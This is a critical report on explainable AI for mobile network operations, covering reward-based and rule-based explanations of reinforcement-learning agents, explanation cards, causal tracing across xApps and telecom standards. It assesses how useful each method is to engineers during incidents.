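These differences in computing time matter to an xApp but not to an engineer with ten minutes. The Shapley method used only 16 samples, so its results varied from run to run. If the time grows in proportion to the samples, the engineer could use 1,600 and wait 1.5 seconds. When operators have minutes to decide, a buyer should therefore choose a method for its fidelity rather than its speed. Basaran and Dressler found Integrated Gradients the most faithful of the three. Their results for the other two conflict: they rank attention last in the text, but in their direct comparisons it came closer to Integrated Gradients than the Shapley method did.

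While the faster loops are running, other software has to check their decisions. Soundrarajan and colleagues built such a checker for an xApp that divides capacity between three kinds of service every 250 milliseconds. A small decision tree predicts which service a user has from the user's traffic. If the prediction is wrong, the traffic may have drifted from what the xApp learned in training.

The tree was right 82 per cent of the time on partly synthetic data. Even if it checked only one user at each decision, it would be wrong about 43 times a minute. An unusual rise in warnings might indicate a real problem, but an engineer could not follow up every warning.

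### Why the antenna tilted up

An engineer who disagrees with a change of tilt will usually want to know why the agent did not choose the opposite. Terra, Inam and Fersman (2022) designed a method for this at Ericsson called Both Ends Explanations for Reinforcement Learning (*BEERL*). It connects the inputs at one end of the agent with the types of reward at the other. It builds on reward decomposition, which predicts each type of reward separately.

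Here is an invented comparison for one antenna:

| Predicted future reward | Tilt up | Tilt down | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5.1 | 4.2 | +0.9 |
| Signal quality | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |
| **Total** | **7.1** | **6.8** | **+0.3** |

BEERL goes further than reward decomposition by also showing how much each input contributed to each reward. It might show that weak signals at the edge of the cell account for most of the coverage figure. The engineer could then read, "The antenna was tilted up to reach phones at the edge of the cell, with some loss of signal quality." She could check both claims against measurements.

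*BEERL* reports that the explanations revealed biases between the types of reward in tests on antenna tilt and two toy problems, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers corrected these biases by changing the rewards' weights. That is a job for developers, and an engineer on duty would have no reason to do it during an incident.

An explanation based on rewards also leaves out whatever the rewards leave out. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes a simulated tilt task in which the agent earns 0.6 points for signal strength above −110 dBm and 0.4 for signal quality above 13 dB. Raising a weak signal from −125 to −112 dBm earns nothing, because both values are below the threshold, although the phone's user might notice the improvement. An engineer would not be able to see from the coverage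 bar that the agent ignores this improvement.

Another option is to build explanations into the agent itself. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra report in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* that such an agent performed almost as well as the best opaque one and better than the best rule of thumb in use. Its explanations of its general behaviour agreed closely with those from two established attribution methods. This agreement is encouraging, but the explanations could still be wrong if all three methods share a mistake.

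### What "low (86%)" means

Autonomous Policy Explanations (APE) describes how an agent usually behaves. It takes a record of past decisions, replaces each measurement with a word such as "low" or "high", and finds which combinations of these words occurred with each action. An engineer can ask when the agent takes a particular action, or what it does under a given condition.

Ericsson's *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026) gives an example from an energy-saving agent. Asked when it activates an antenna, the system gives two rules. The first is that "the throughput on layer 2 is low (86%)". The second is that throughput on layer 2 is low and layers 1 and 3 are heavily used (67%). The layers are presumably frequency bands that cover the same area.

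Terra and colleagues list several ways to calculate a percentage like the one in the first rule, and they mean different things. The rule sounds like a prediction that when throughput on layer 2 is low, the agent will activate an antenna 86 per cent of the time. Suppose the record contains 1,000 decisions. Throughput was low in 600 of them, and the agent activated an antenna in 86 of those 600 and in 100 overall.

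| Possible meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Of all activations, the share that came when throughput was low | 86 ÷ 100 | 86% |
| Of all times when throughput was low, the share in which the agent activated an antenna | 86 ÷ 600 | 14% |
| Of all decisions, the share in which both were true | 86 ÷ 1,000 | 9% |

The white paper does not say which calculation it used, but 86 and 67 per cent make more sense as shares of all activations than as predictions. If they were predictions, the second rule would mean that the agent activated antennas less readily when the other two layers were busy, which would be a strange way to run a network. If they are shares, an engineer who took the first rule as a prediction could expect far too many activations. She would also miss the more useful finding that the other layers were busy in about three-quarters of the low-throughput activations.

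The example leaves out several other things she would need:

- **The threshold for "low".** Terra and colleagues point out that an expert might call signal quality high above 13 dB, while a threshold of 10 dB separates the agent's actions better. The software's "high" may therefore not be the engineer's.
- **The reason for the low throughput.** Either few people are using layer 2, or many people are getting poor service from it.
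- **The exceptions.** If 86 per cent is a share of activations, the other 14 per cent happened when throughput was not low, and the first rule does not cover them.
- **The present case.** The rules summarise past decisions, so they do not say what will happen in the cell she is looking at.

Terra and colleagues turned APE's answers into rules and tested them in the simulated tilt task, which had seven base stations and 10,000 phones. The rules matched the agent's actual choices 72 per cent of the time. A new method that groups similar situations and uses six levels instead of two raised this to 80 per cent. However, its full description of the agent contained about 20 conditions, too many to read during an incident.

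Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the simulated antennas instead of the agent. The agent averaged 0.554 points out of a possible 1. A two-level set of rules that matched only 70 per cent of the agent's choices scored 0.544, while the set that matched 80 per cent scored 0.505. The rules that imitated the agent best were therefore not the best at running the network. If a readable controller really earns only 2 per cent less reward, a network company should consider using it instead of explaining the opaque agent.

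The researchers used a language model only to turn the engineer's question into a database query. They used a fixed template for the answer because the three language models they tried left out some of the information.

### The Telenor energy saver

Ericsson's example comes from its work with Telenor, a Norwegian network company. Ericsson (2023) announced that the two companies would work on energy use and explainable AI, including trials in a live test network. According to the 2026 white paper, engineers used Shapley values to check the energy-saving agent before deployment and APE to check its behaviour afterwards. Ericsson says the methods were later deployed in a customer's network and led the customer to trust moving the agent from the simulator to the live network.

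This is the vendor's own claim, and the source it cites does not confirm it. Telenor describes a "proof of concept", with an agent trained on real data in a simulated environment. The announcement reports simulated energy savings of up to 4 per cent for radio units, on top of existing power-saving features. Telecom Ramblings' *Telenor and Ericsson successfully co-create Agentic AI for radio controls* (2025) dates the announcement to 5 March 2025, 15 months before the white paper. The agent may have gone live in between, but neither company gives figures from a live network in these documents.

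The claim about trust is also hard to assess. Since APE came after deployment, it cannot have persuaded Telenor to deploy the agent. The Shapley values could have, but Ericsson does not report what Telenor's engineers learned from them or whether they rejected any earlier version.

Feature attribution can also give a misleading picture of energy use. Malakalapalli, Gudepu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI for Energy Efficient Open Radio Access Networks*, predicted a base station's power consumption and explained the predictions with Shapley values and LIME. For one model, the Shapley values associated higher throughput with higher consumption, while LIME showed throughput lowering it. Both can be right, because LIME explained a single prediction and the Shapley values summarised many. An engineer who saw only one explanation could still draw the wrong conclusion.

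For a decision within minutes, she would be better off with a forecast and its assumptions. Suppose the energy saver has switched off layer 2 near a stadium (the details are invented):

> **Stadium 3: layer 2 is off.** Layers 1 and 3 should stay below 60% until 23:30.
> **Assumes:** an ordinary Tuesday. The system has no events calendar.
> **To override:** switching layer 2 on takes 3 minutes.

If the engineer knows that a match ends at 22:50, she doesn't need Shapley values or rules about past activations to see why the forecast is wrong and that she has to act by 22:47.

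### Stating a goal and learning why it failed

In intent-based management, staff state what the network should achieve and leave the software to work out how. An *intent* might be that a factory's slice of the network must deliver data within 20 milliseconds. Software at the business level passes the goal to the service level, which divides it among the radio, transport and core parts of the network. Reports then go back up through the same levels.

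Ericsson wants these reports to explain why the software rejected an intent, why it cannot meet one, and why it took an action or needed an observation. In Ericsson's example, a slice has the status "Degraded", and the explanation is that the expectation for end-to-end latency is unmet. If the intent had several parts, this helps by identifying the one that failed. But it does not explain why that part failed, and an engineer could not act on it.

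The cause of a failure may not appear in any single part's report. Suppose the software gives the radio, transport and core parts delay limits of 9, 7 and 6 milliseconds. Each part uses its full limit and reports success, but the total delay is 22 milliseconds, which misses the factory's goal of 20. A useful explanation would be, "All parts are within their limits, but the limits add up to 22 ms and the goal is 20 ms." The engineer would then change the limits instead of looking for a fault.

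Vendors already promote such systems. Amazon's *Nokia and AWS showcase industry first agentic AI powered network slicing* describes software that measures data rates and delays and adjusts the radio network by itself to meet the guarantees made to business customers. As the software does more by itself, engineers depend more on its reports to notice that a goal was badly set.

### Logged evidence and explanation cards

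The 3C framework aims to link each explanation to the evidence behind it. Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap in AI-Driven Optical Networks with Structured Explainability*, designed it for networks that carry data as light through fibre. It has three steps:

1. **Capture.** When the model makes a decision, the system logs the inputs, the output and the circumstances, such as the load and the available paths.
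2. **Characterize.** An explanation method works out which inputs mattered and how they interacted.
3. **Communicate.** An "explanation card" gives the engineer a short reason, the main factors and something to verify. It links back to the log.

The suggested check is the best part of the card, because it gives the engineer something to do if she has doubts.

#### Choosing a route in a simulator

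In one of the two case studies, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses routes in a simulated optical network. The researchers trained a surrogate model to imitate the agent and calculated Shapley values for the surrogate. The most important input was the amount of free spectrum (unused capacity on a fibre). When the researchers blocked certain actions in advance, free spectrum became one of the least important inputs.

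Free spectrum probably had low importance because the block had already removed the routes without enough of it, so the agent no longer needed to check. An engineer who read "free spectrum: low importance" might wrongly conclude that the system ignored whether a route had room. This case study also produced general guidelines for developers rather than a card for a particular decision.

#### Predicting signal quality

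In the other case study, a model predicts whether a light signal will arrive with few enough errors. It does this before anyone sets up the connection. *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks* (Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model explained these predictions using Shapley values for 12 inputs and figures for how pairs of inputs interacted. The researchers compared this prompt with a simpler one that contained only the individual Shapley values. Two judges rated the explanations for 40 predictions without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

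| Rating | Simple prompt | Prompt with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Covers the most important points | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Useful (out of 5) | 3.77 | 4.38 |

With 80 judgements for each prompt, the difference in correctness is a single judgement. The gain in usefulness is larger, but the new prompt also had a more detailed structure, which may explain the gain better than the interaction figures do. The choice of language model probably mattered more than either. An earlier system based on ChatGPT 3.5 reached only 65 per cent correctness in a separate evaluation, and even the simple prompt did far better here.

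"Correct" meant that the text agreed with the Shapley values, so a text could be rated correct even if the Shapley values described the model poorly. The prompt is also risky because, when an input's effect contradicts engineering knowledge, it instructs the language model to look for an interaction that explains the effect and revise its conclusion. Sometimes that will be right, but a strange effect can also be the first sign of a faulty model, and a fluent explanation could hide the fault.

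The framework paper concludes from this test that written explanations seem more useful than charts, and that non-specialist staff can act on two sentences. The test supports neither conclusion, because both prompts produced written text and both judges were senior researchers in explainable AI for optical networks. Rezaei and colleagues also do not report how long a card takes to produce, so a buyer would have to measure it.

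### Tracing a chain of agents

A card explains one decision by one model, and 3C describes explaining a combination of models as an open problem. *Context Graph* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to follow a chain of decisions across several agents. The system records policies, measurements, decisions and alerts as points in a graph, with links between them.

In their simulated example, the chain takes about two seconds:

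| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 240.0 | A policy gives priority to a slice for urgent traffic |
| 294.0 | Cell 10 reports heavy traffic |
| 294.4 | An xApp raises the transmit power of cell 10 |
| 295.0 | Neighbouring cell 2 reports a signal-quality drop of 1.2 dB |
| 295.9 | Another xApp moves capacity in cell 2 to the urgent slice |
| 296.0 | Ordinary data traffic in cell 2 has lost 7.1 megabits a second |
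| 296.1 | An alert reports a broken service guarantee in cell 2 |

Without the chain, an engineer would start with cell 2 and might blame the xApp that moved the capacity. With the graph, she can trace the problem back to the power increase in cell 10. The graph's answer separates observed facts, possible causes, effects supported by a model, and unresolved questions, so she can tell a measurement from an inference.

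#### Telling causes from coincidences

The software first labels every effect that a decision could physically have had as a "candidate effect". It then uses a model of the radio network to estimate what would have happened without the decision. If the estimate differs enough from what actually happened, the software changes the label to "causes".

Without this check, Wang and colleagues relied only on which events happened close together, and more than nine in ten of the supposed causes were wrong. With the check and a typical error of 2 dB in the radio model, 87.3 per cent of the causes they identified were real, and they found 86.6 per cent of all the real ones. The share of identified causes that were real stayed above 83 per cent when traffic data arrived a minute late, but fell to around 50 per cent when the radio model had a severe error of 8 dB.

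An engineer usually depends on more than one causal link. The example contains two, and if errors are independent, both are right about 76 per cent of the time (0.873 × 0.873). With the severe error, this falls to about 25 per cent. The word "verified" beside each decision is therefore too strong, and "supported by the radio model" would be more accurate.

#### Delays

Looking up a chain took about 0.005 milliseconds, even in a graph with 45,000 points. The causal check took up to 2 seconds for 24 cells and half an hour of data. Both are fast enough for decisions made in minutes. The check may become too slow for larger networks, though, because it took about 28 times as long for 24 cells as for 6. A company with thousands of cells might have to run it region by region.

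Recording the events accurately could be harder than searching them. In the example, only a tenth of a second separates the change in cell 2 from the measurement of its effect, so a small clock error could make the effect appear to come before the cause. Suppliers also have no common format for recording what an xApp decided. If a record is missing, the software has to infer the decision from later measurements.

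### When several agents change the same cell

Agents can interfere with one another even when each action is sensible on its own. Suppose the energy saver switches off a layer because traffic is light. The tilt agent then detects weak signals nearby and points another antenna upwards, which increases interference. A power-control agent responds by raising the power of a third cell, and the extra load makes the energy saver switch the layer back on. The engineer could have a correct explanation of every step and still not know which agent to stop.

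The method in the Context Graph can also miss overlapping causes, because it removes one decision at a time and works out what would have happened without it. Suppose two agents each take an action that is enough by itself to reduce a cell's spare capacity to zero. Removing either action alone changes nothing, because the other still uses up the capacity. The software may therefore label neither as a cause. A supplier should test what happens when the software removes both decisions together.

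During an incident, a list of recent changes might help more than a complete graph. It would show every change to the affected cell and its neighbours in the past 15 minutes, which agent made it, and whether the engineer can undo it. If two agents keep reversing each other's changes, the engineer would easily see this and could pause one of them while someone else looks for the cause. Producing the list requires good records but no causal model.

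### What the standards require

Telecommunications depends on shared standards, but many of the documents that mention explainable AI are studies or architectures rather than specifications that a buyer can write into a contract and test equipment against.

- **3GPP**, which develops the standards for mobile networks, has a specification for intent-driven management, TS 28.312. Its intent reports can state that a goal is unmet and give reasons. By contrast, TR 28.908 is a study that discusses explainability as part of trustworthy machine learning. Basaran and Dressler cite another 3GPP study, on private networks, to show the need for safety and reliability. It does not oblige anyone to explain a decision.
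- **TM Forum**, an industry association, specifies an interface, TMF921, through which systems exchange intents and reports on them.
- **The O-RAN Alliance** specifies how software receives measurements, policies and alerts. According to Wang and colleagues, there is no corresponding standard for recording xApps' decisions, and they propose one.
- **ETSI**, a European standards body, published a report on the "explicability and transparency" of AI in 2023 and later a technical specification, TS 104 224. They concern AI in general and not the work of an operations centre.
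- **ITU-T**, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency, describes in Recommendation Y.3172 how machine learning fits into a network. It is an architecture for the software, and ITU-T recommendations are voluntary unless national law adopts them.

The intent reports come closest to a requirement for explanations, but a report can follow the format and give only "latency unmet" as the reason. A network company should specify what the reason must contain, such as the part of the network responsible, the measured value and the age of the data. It should also require suppliers to record every agent's decisions in one format, with synchronised clocks, because it cannot trace a chain of decisions that they did not record.

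### Tests with network engineers

Network engineers do not appear to have made decisions in any of the published tests of BEERL, APE, the 3C framework, the Context Graph or the explanations on the radio testbed. The only human judges were the two researchers who rated the language model's texts. Telenor's engineers may have used Ericsson's explanations, but neither company has published what the engineers did with them.

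*Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders* argues that most research on explainable AI ignores who will receive the explanation, although network companies, legal authorities and customers have different goals.

A network company could start with a fairly cheap trial, using recorded alarms in a simulator. The cause should lie in the cell that raised the alarm in half of the cases, and in a neighbouring cell in the other half. Engineers would have five minutes to name the cause and choose an action, some with the Context Graph and others with only a list of recent changes. Several of the graph's causal chains should contain a wrong link, because the published error rates suggest that engineers will meet such links regularly. If engineers with the graph find more of the causes in neighbouring cells but also follow the wrong links, the company will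 have to decide whether to use the graph during an incident or only afterwards.
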